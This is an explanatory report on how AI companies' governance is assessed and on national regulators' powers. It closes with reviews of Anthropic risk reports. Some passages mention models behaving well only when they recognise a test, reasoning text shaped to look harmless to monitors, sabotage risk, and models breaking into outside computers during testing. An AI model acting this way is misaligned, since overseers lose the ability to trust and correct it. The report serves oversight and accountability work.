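# Assessing how organisations govern AI: document review, direct observation and continuous monitoring

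## Policies, practice and the ways of checking them

Organisational AI governance is the set of roles, rules, decisions and habits by which an organisation controls the risks of the AI it builds or uses. Some of this is written down. A company that develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time) usually has a safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It also has internal procedures, job descriptions and minutes of meetings. The unwritten part is what people do in their daily work, including when a launch is running late. Researchers who study organisations use the term "decoupling" for the gap between the practice an organisation formally adopts and what it does day to day.

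Customers, insurers and governments increasingly want to know how wide the gap is between AI companies' policies and their practice. Several governments have set up national AI safety bodies to assess advanced AI, and private assessors work alongside them. So far, most of these assessors have focused on the AI models themselves.

### What governance covers and what a model test leaves out

Governance at a frontier developer includes rules on who may approve the release of a new model and on what evidence. It also covers the risk assessments that staff carry out before a release and the plan for incidents, such as who gets called at night and who has the authority to take a model offline. Security rules determine, for instance, who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The board oversees all of this, but its oversight is useful only if bad news reaches the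 directors and they can act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, adds the company's safety culture and how clearly it assigns responsibility, which are both harder to write down.

Testing a model shows almost nothing about how an organisation governs AI. Testers give the model tasks, such as writing working attack code, and measure how well it performs or how easily its safeguards fail. The result applies to one version of the model in one configuration. It does not show who decided to release that version, who read the result, or whether a bad result would have changed anything.

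Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for the mistake of examining one part of a company correctly and then drawing a conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen. First, a developer runs many models at once, including internal research versions and variants for particular customers, so an assessor may find the flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier system. Second, engineers can change a system after the test without changing the model, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Third, parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help with them inside software that lets it take long chains of actions. Fourth, a company may guard its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, which would let a thief run the model without the product's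 safeguards. The same error can also make risk look too high, since a model with alarming capabilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

They are arguing for a new auditing profession, and they support their case with reasoning and examples rather than a count of how often assessors have gone wrong. But the basic point doesn't depend on such a count, because a tester cannot learn a release procedure from a model's answers.

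Model tests offer some indirect evidence about governance. Brundage and colleagues report that UK and US government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which suggests that somebody in those companies could act on bad news. If testers quickly break a safeguard the company promised in its framework, something in the organisation has failed, though the test doesn't show what. Information about governance also helps an assessor decide how far to trust everything else the company hands over. An auditor needs to know who wrote the risk reports and test summaries, and what incentives they had.

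### The vocabulary of checking

Writers on AI use the words for checking loosely. The broadest is assessment, which in Brundage and colleagues' usage covers both verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation). The narrower terms differ in who does the checking and what they conclude from it:

- An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, so that others can rely on the result.
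- An inspection is an examination by officials, who usually have legal authority to enter premises, open records and question staff. They may come without warning.
- Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that an organisation meets a named standard, valid for a set time and scope.
- Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. It concerns the checker, not the company.
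- Continuous monitoring is the collection of evidence of compliance between audits, by automated checks, standing access or required reports.

Published work does not always observe these distinctions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that the UK's national accreditation service could "certify" firms that test AI, though the stricter word is "accredit". Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, use "audit" for inspection and monitoring as well. Readers therefore need to check which activity a writer means by "audit".

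Stein and colleagues also distinguish audits of governance, of security and of the model, and divide each into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different parties can take different steps. For example, a company may collect the evidence and a public body may judge it, but the quality of that judgement is limited by what the company chose to collect.

The distinction between document review and direct assessment matters most for finding out what an organisation really does. A document review relies on policies, reports and written statements supplied by the organisation. In a direct assessment, the assessor gathers evidence first-hand through interviews, observation, system records and repeated tests. An audit may use either method or both, so readers can tell little about a report's strength from the word "audit" on its cover.

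Financial auditors also distinguish between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness when they assess a control, meaning any rule or mechanism meant to keep a risk in check. A control's design is effective if it would manage the risk provided that people followed it. Its operation is effective if it worked as intended over a period. An assessor can judge design in one sitting from a good description, but to judge operation they have to reconstruct what happened over that period.

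### One rule and four questions

A company might have a rule that nobody may release a model without a safety sign-off. An assessor can ask whether the rule exists, whether there is a record of each sign-off, whether the record is true, and whether the reviewer could really have said no.

An assessor can use documents alone to confirm that the rule exists and to judge its design. To confirm that it exists, the assessor asks for the policy and checks who approved it and when it took effect. Judging the design starts with the word "release", which might cover only public launches, or might also cover use by the company's own staff, a preview for a business partner, a version tuned for one customer, or a new tool added to an old model. If it covers only public launches, the company can follow the rule and still run its riskiest model internally without review. The policy should also state what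 the reviewer must see before signing, whether the reviewer reports to the manager responsible for the launch, and what happens if the reviewer refuses.

A document review can cover the sign-off records, but those records alone do not show whether every release was signed off. Suppose the company hands over twelve signed forms for the past year. To check whether there were only twelve releases, the assessor needs a list of releases from a source that the keepers of the forms do not control, such as the logs of the system that deploys models. If the logs show fifteen releases, then either three went out without review or somebody lost three forms.

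When every configuration change counts as a release, there can be hundreds of releases, and the assessor will probably check only a sample. A small sample can easily miss lapses. If staff skip the sign-off for one release in ten, a random sample of ten releases will contain no lapses about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and a sample of twenty will contain none about 12% of the time. Major launches are few enough to check one by one, so this problem mainly affects small changes.

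A completed form can also be false, often for mundane reasons. The reviewer may have signed off on a version of the model that engineers replaced two days later, somebody may have filled in the date a month afterwards, or the attached summary may leave out a test run that went badly. Asking for more paperwork rarely helps, because the same people will have written it. The assessor needs evidence from outside the form, such as time stamps, raw test logs and the tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors rerun a sample of a company's internal evaluations to confirm that staff conducted them as described, and use statistical signatures to check that the model under audit is the one in service. Both methods improve the odds of finding a false record, but Brundage and colleagues place them at the second of their four levels of audit confidence and concede that audits at the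 lower two levels are better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception.

Suppose that all fifteen releases have accurate forms, and that every form records an approval. These forms could come from a company where the reviewer raises problems early and engineers fix them all before signing, or from one where a refusal would end the reviewer's career. Brundage and colleagues mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off prematurely to meet a launch date, and the forms would not show such pressure.

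To tell the two companies apart, an assessor looks for occasions when the answer was no, or "not yet", and finds out what happened next. The assessor asks whether the launch moved, who overruled whom, how many days the reviewer had between receiving the test results and the announced date, and who decides the reviewer's pay. Documents sometimes help, as when minutes record an objection, but a file assembled by the company rarely contains such a record. Interviews are more promising. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to question staff across safety, security, policy and product to learn how decisions get made "in practice vs. policy".

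Interviews can also mislead, because an employee may be afraid to speak or may sincerely share a comfortable view that the whole team has talked itself into. Separate accounts that agree with each other and with the system records are much stronger evidence than a single account. The best evidence would probably be a refusal to approve a launch that senior people wanted, provided the refusal was upheld. A year without refusals is not evidence either way.

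### National AI safety bodies

The first national AI safety bodies date from late 2023. According to the AI Security Institute's pages, the UK launched the institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit that November, out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, and its staff now work within the Cabinet Office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The American one is in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers under the EU's AI Act.

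The British and American bodies have mostly tested models. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, tasked the institute with "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". The AI Security Institute's account of its work lists testing before and after release, and research on cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, human influence and other technical subjects. Its examples do not include how companies make release decisions. The institute does mention privileged access to companies' development approaches and support for their safety decisions. That must give its staff some view of practice, but supporting a company's decisions is different from assessing how the company makes them.

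The American record is similar. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the center's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center's latest consultation, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), again concerns the effects of AI systems. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

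There is an argument for leaving things this way. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and recommended that public bodies take on the most safety-critical model tests, while private auditors handle governance under public oversight, because governance audits are already routine elsewhere. They did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked, so the recommendation rests on reasoning more than on testing. Limited public capacity also supports this division. They thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, but ABC News reports that the US center has no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

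Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that private outside assessors of frontier AI also paid comparatively little attention to risk governance or safety culture. The British government has since shown interest in checking claims about how companies develop and test their systems. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it promised details of its support for such work "in the coming months".

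In Britain, even the model tests depend for now on developers' goodwill, because the institute has no legal power to compel access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access resumed after 17 days.

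## What national AI bodies may demand, inspect and order

Legal powers over AI developers vary widely between jurisdictions. The British institute and, for the most part, its American counterpart rely on developers' consent. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, lets officials demand documents from developers and test their models. Since July 2026 it has also let EU officials enter some companies' offices. South Korean law provides for entry too.

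An assessor checking the release rule described earlier would need to read the sign-off forms and deployment logs, access the model, speak to the reviewer, and perhaps visit the office where people made the decision. Legal powers over documents, models, people and premises are separate, and a body that has one often lacks another.

### EU powers over documents and models

The AI Act treats models and systems separately, and officials' powers depend on which they are examining. A general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, can serve many purposes, and a system is the product built on it, such as ChatGPT.

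Under Article 88 of the Act, only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act. Developers that place such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026).

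The duties to assess and reduce risk give the AI Office a reason to ask about governance, because organisations have to carry them out. Most of the relevant developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply, which commits them to assigning responsibility for systemic risk within the company.

The mildest formal power is the request for information. Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. In the release example, this should cover the sign-off forms, and probably the deployment logs if the sign-off is part of how the company controls systemic risk. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's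 authorised representatives reply, often through lawyers, and the company remains responsible for what they write. This arrangement deters false answers more than carefully worded ones, and it never requires a reviewer who nearly refused to sign to speak to an official.

Article 92 also allows the Commission to test the model when the information already gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

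In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out what access to a model includes. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for later ones. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Before appointing them, it considers their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

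The regulation grants employee-level access only to the model and the technology around it. An evaluator might find that the version in use differs from the one the reviewer approved, which would be good evidence about operating effectiveness. The evaluator has no right, however, to read the reviewer's messages or attend the launch meeting.

Article 92 comes closest to addressing governance where it provides for a "structured dialogue" before any request for access. The AI Office can use this dialogue to ask about internal testing, safeguards and other internal procedures for reducing risk. The Act lists no fine for a developer that declines to take part.

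If the office finds a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Even a recall is formally a request, but under Article 101 a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding documents, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

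Fining a developer takes time. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

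The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's own commitments binding. The AI Office then has to check whether the developer is keeping them in practice.

### EU powers over premises and staff

Officials' powers to enter offices and question employees come from EU product law, not from Articles 91 to 93. Regulation 2019/1020, on market surveillance, requires member states to give their authorities the power to demand documents, carry out unannounced on-site inspections, enter business premises and take products off the market.

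The AI Act extends market surveillance to AI systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), national market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market, and can request documents, evaluate the systems and impose fines. An employer that screens job applicants with AI would normally answer to one of these authorities, unless the developer runs the system itself.

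The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved part of this work from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The amended Article 75 makes the Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which seems to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same rule covers AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure and AI systems that banks or the police provide.

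The Omnibus also added Article 75a, which sets out what the AI Office's inspectors may do. They can enter business premises within the EU, examine and copy records in any medium, and seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. They can ask staff for explanations, orally or in writing, and record the answers. The office may order a company to give access to its systems and to preserve data that could show whether it complied.

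The AI Office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It must tell the national authority before an inspection, but it need not tell the company the subject and purpose until the inspection happens, so it can make surprise visits. If the company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them and can call in the police. Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

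Under the amended EU AI Act, a company that keeps refusing can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. That would be about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. The AI Office can also impose fines and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

Inspectors with these powers could carry out most of the checks needed in the release example. They could copy the deployment logs from the system that produced them and ask the reviewer, on the record, what happened in the week before launch.

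The AI Office can use Article 75a to inspect only if it has a question about a system, such as ChatGPT, and not just about the model underneath. This is because Article 75a covers systems, while the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk belongs to the rules on models. Article 75a restricts the use of information from an inspection to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which might allow inspectors to use what they find in a case about the model, but the courts have not yet settled this.

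Many of the rules that would help inspectors learn how an organisation governs AI also do not apply yet. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to run risk management and quality management systems, and inspectors could check whether practice matches the written policies. The Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, inspectors can mainly check compliance with the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

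The power of entry also stops at the EU's borders, and the American developers make most of their release decisions in the United States. An inspector can enter a Dublin office and ask for records, but cannot insist on attending a meeting in San Francisco.

### The first months of EU enforcement

The Commission announced on 1 September 2026 that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already described the requests as the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

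The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in their dealings with the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their risk assessments and other special duties.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. A model developer must supply whatever the Commission requests under Article 91. Both kinds of request produce written answers from companies, which are material for a document review. AFP described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

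According to its guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office starts routine supervision with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Engineers may well be more candid in a technical discussion than in a letter that their lawyers have checked, but outsiders can't tell how hard the office pressed or what it accepted. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued before the powers took effect that the office's first months of enforcement would affect whether developers took the Code of Practice seriously.

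The Commission's public tone hardened after July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

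In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into the two companies over these incidents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The duties fall on developers that have placed a model on the EU market, and the incidents happened during testing, so the answer may depend on whether the models involved were already available in Europe. If the Act does not cover what companies do with unreleased models, the AI Office has little power over some of their riskiest work.

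The office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is about one person for each company that received a letter. The Omnibus added a requirement that the office have adequate resources but gave no figure.

American policy can also obstruct access. In spring 2026 the Commission sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. CNBC's sources said Anthropic replied that it needed the US government's permission, and PPC Land reported that the Commission announced an agreement only on 1 June. Since August, companies that refuse access have risked a fine, but a company facing an American objection might still choose to pay it. EU officials cannot collect a model's weights from a data centre in the United States.

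### Access by consent in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to compel access, so it can begin an assessment only when a company agrees, and the company can limit what the institute sees and for how long. If a developer refuses, the institute can complain to ministers or the public, but this would somewhat strain the relationship it relies on for its next test. The institute also had no legal way to object to the White House's reported request in September 2026 that developers withhold new models.

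Developers may be more forthcoming with a body that works by consent than with one that could fine them. But access by consent is least reliable when an assessor most needs it, because a company with something to hide can stop cooperating.

### The United States and the June 2026 order

The American center likewise tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements cover models, usually before their release, and give the center no general right to question staff or inspect offices.

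President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of powerful systems to run safety tests and share the results with the government before release. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that has a similar aim but does not compel developers.

Under the order, as PPC Land describes it, federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government and developers choose jointly. Defense One's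 *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration shelved it after industry complaints.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or government approval for new models. A developer that declines to take part therefore breaks no rule and faces no penalty under the order.

The government would learn little about how a company governs itself even from full participation, because the benchmark measures only what a model can do in cyberspace. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, argues that the government should at least also examine the data pipelines and deployment around the model, though that would still be an examination of technology.

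Matthew Ferren, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the leading American developers to take part in the voluntary scheme, if only to head off stricter rules. Craig McDonogh, a governance consultant, points out that careful companies will join and gain a form of endorsement, while careless ones can stay away without penalty. Both could easily be right, but McDonogh's point is more worrying for an assessor, because a voluntary scheme tends to produce the least evidence about the companies that most need checking.

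Outsiders have also struggled to find out how the scheme works. In a letter of 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups urged Trump to publish the framework that agencies had drawn up under the order. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that the public should know its standards and structure, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Secrecy also means that an outsider who hears that a model has "been through" government review can't tell what the reviewers examined.

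### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace this voluntary arrangement with legal powers. Three major proposals were pending as of 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, some of which rely on private auditors.

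Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. That would make governance harder to assess, since the regulator could examine a company but would have no fixed rule to hold it to. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This would give the regulator a natural point at which to ask for evidence, because the developer couldn't proceed without its approval. But the regulator would not learn from the approval process alone how a company uses a model internally before release, or what happens afterwards.

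The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on direct assessment, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators working alongside staff could notice problems that a questionnaire would miss, such as a reviewer receiving test results the evening before a launch. How much they could learn would depend on whether they were allowed to read internal messages, attend release meetings and talk to staff without a manager present.

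The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the least advanced of the three proposals, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

### South Korea's power to investigate on site

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Article 40, as enacted, lets the ministry demand materials from an AI company when it suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint about one. Its officials may also enter the company's offices and examine books, documents and other material. The duties include managing risk across the life of the largest AI systems, so an inspector could legitimately ask how a company handles risk in practice.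 In this respect, the Korean power is better suited to examining governance than the EU's power of entry, which does not cover the corresponding duties for models.

Its sanctions are much weaker. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. A fine that small would hardly matter to a large foreign developer, though the developer might well care about a public finding that it had broken the law.

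The table sets out the powers in force in December 2026. It leaves out the proposals in Congress.

| Body and scope | Documents | Models or systems | People | Premises | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, up to employee-level access | No power to interview staff; dialogue with the company | No | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
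| EU AI Office, systems it alone supervises | Yes | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, within the EU | Fines, daily penalties and police help |
| EU national authorities, other AI systems | Yes | Yes | Depends on national law | Yes | Fines under national rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent | No legal penalty |
| US center and June 2026 order | By consent | By agreement; up to 30 days' early access under the order | By consent | By consent | No legal penalty |
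| South Korea's science ministry | Yes | Through materials it demands or examines on site | No separate interview power | Yes | Corrective order; fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring it |

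## How a review of documents works and what it can show

A body that assesses an AI company usually begins by reading documents, whatever its legal powers. In its first requests to developers, the AI Office asked for written answers, and a private reviewer with no legal powers can still read what companies publish. The reviewer compares the documents with a list of criteria, asks the company about anything missing or odd, and reports how well the evidence supports the company's claims.

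### The steps of a review

The criteria for a review can come from a law, from the reviewer's own view of good practice, or from promises the company has made. The choice affects the result, because a company with a modest safety framework could keep every promise in it and still fail a stricter outside standard. Criteria also need to be specific enough for a company to fail them. Almost any policy would satisfy "the company makes release decisions responsibly". A reviewer can much more easily check whether somebody outside the product team approves each release.

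The reviewer then requests evidence, such as policies, minutes, test reports and lists of who is responsible for what. The request should state the period it covers and ask for dated versions, because a policy the board approved last week does not show how staff handled releases in the spring.

The reviewer next matches each document to a criterion. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, for example, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected relevant excerpts from leading AI companies' public documents for each safety and security measure in a late draft of the Code. An excerpt shows that a company has written about a subject, but not that it does what it wrote. If there is no excerpt, the company may lack the practice or may not publish it, and the reviewer has to ask which.

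Comparing the documents also reveals contradictions. A framework might give a safety committee the final say on releases, while a job description gives it to the head of product. A summary might overstate the test results. The reviewer raises these contradictions with the company, preferably by asking questions that someone has to look up the answers to, because general assurances are easy to write.

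Finally, the reviewer grades the evidence and writes a report. Grading the evidence separately from the conclusion is useful because a company can reach a correct conclusion for bad reasons. Readers also need to know what the reviewer saw and whether the company could edit or block the report.

### What the EU Code makes developers write down

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires two main documents from signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

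The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which covers the whole company. It describes how the company assesses and reduces risks, which levels of risk it accepts, what safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. It also estimates when the company's models will reach the next risk level. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

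The second document, the Model Report, covers a particular model. The company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also include the results of relevant tests and, for each test, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can therefore compare a summary with some of the raw material, although the company draws the samples itself.

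A company should give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest if it thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must update the report before it launches a deliberate change that undermines the original justification. Giving the model new tools can be such a change. An official who had the deployment logs could compare their dates with the report's version history.

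For organisational governance, the most useful requirement is probably the framework assessment, which a company carries out at least once a year. It must record any departures from its own framework and the reasons for them. The company assesses itself, so it could leave out an embarrassing case, but if it reports no departures, somebody could later disprove that claim.

An organisation can meet the Code's commitment on assigning responsibility by having an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. A reviewer can check this on an organisation chart. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A reviewer would want to see the questions and the response rate as well as the result.

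The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. Developers that have not signed must still report their safety measures to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Grading companies from the outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a document review by outsiders. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. That edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, risk assessment, and governance and accountability.

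The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions on matters companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and the financial ties between companies and their outside testers. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and then averaged the domain grades.

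| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

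All four companies that ignored the survey scored D- or F overall. This may be because careless companies don't answer surveys, or because the panel had less to give them credit for. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. The criteria also reflect the institute's own priorities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers can't see how much the experts disagreed, because their individual grades are confidential.

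The more basic limit is that the institute cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Press reports and former employees can fill some of these gaps. For example, the panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

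### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A reviewer can learn more with access to confidential material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act against its developer's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from its behavioural tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold.

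METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions to confirm or explain. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous capability. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, METR had done only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

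One of the checklist answers turned out to be doubtful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises the text itself, that pressure may teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, so METR asked how much of this pressure there had been. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

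A follow-up question can therefore correct an honest mistake. But Anthropic itself investigated and reported back, and a company that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer. Brundage and colleagues accept the same weakness in AAL-1, the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels. METR likewise could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

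METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main doubts were about the behaviour tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised the same doubt about a later model. For that review, METR saw five redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers reassured METR, but in others Anthropic disclosed flaws in one experiment, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere.

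The clearest dispute concerned a staff survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on answers from 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the key question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it if each had put the chance at 40%, which is too high to be reassuring.

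Five employees had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the colleagues whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

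METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based that judgement of the risk on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Neither source of evidence would help much with a model that a company uses only internally.

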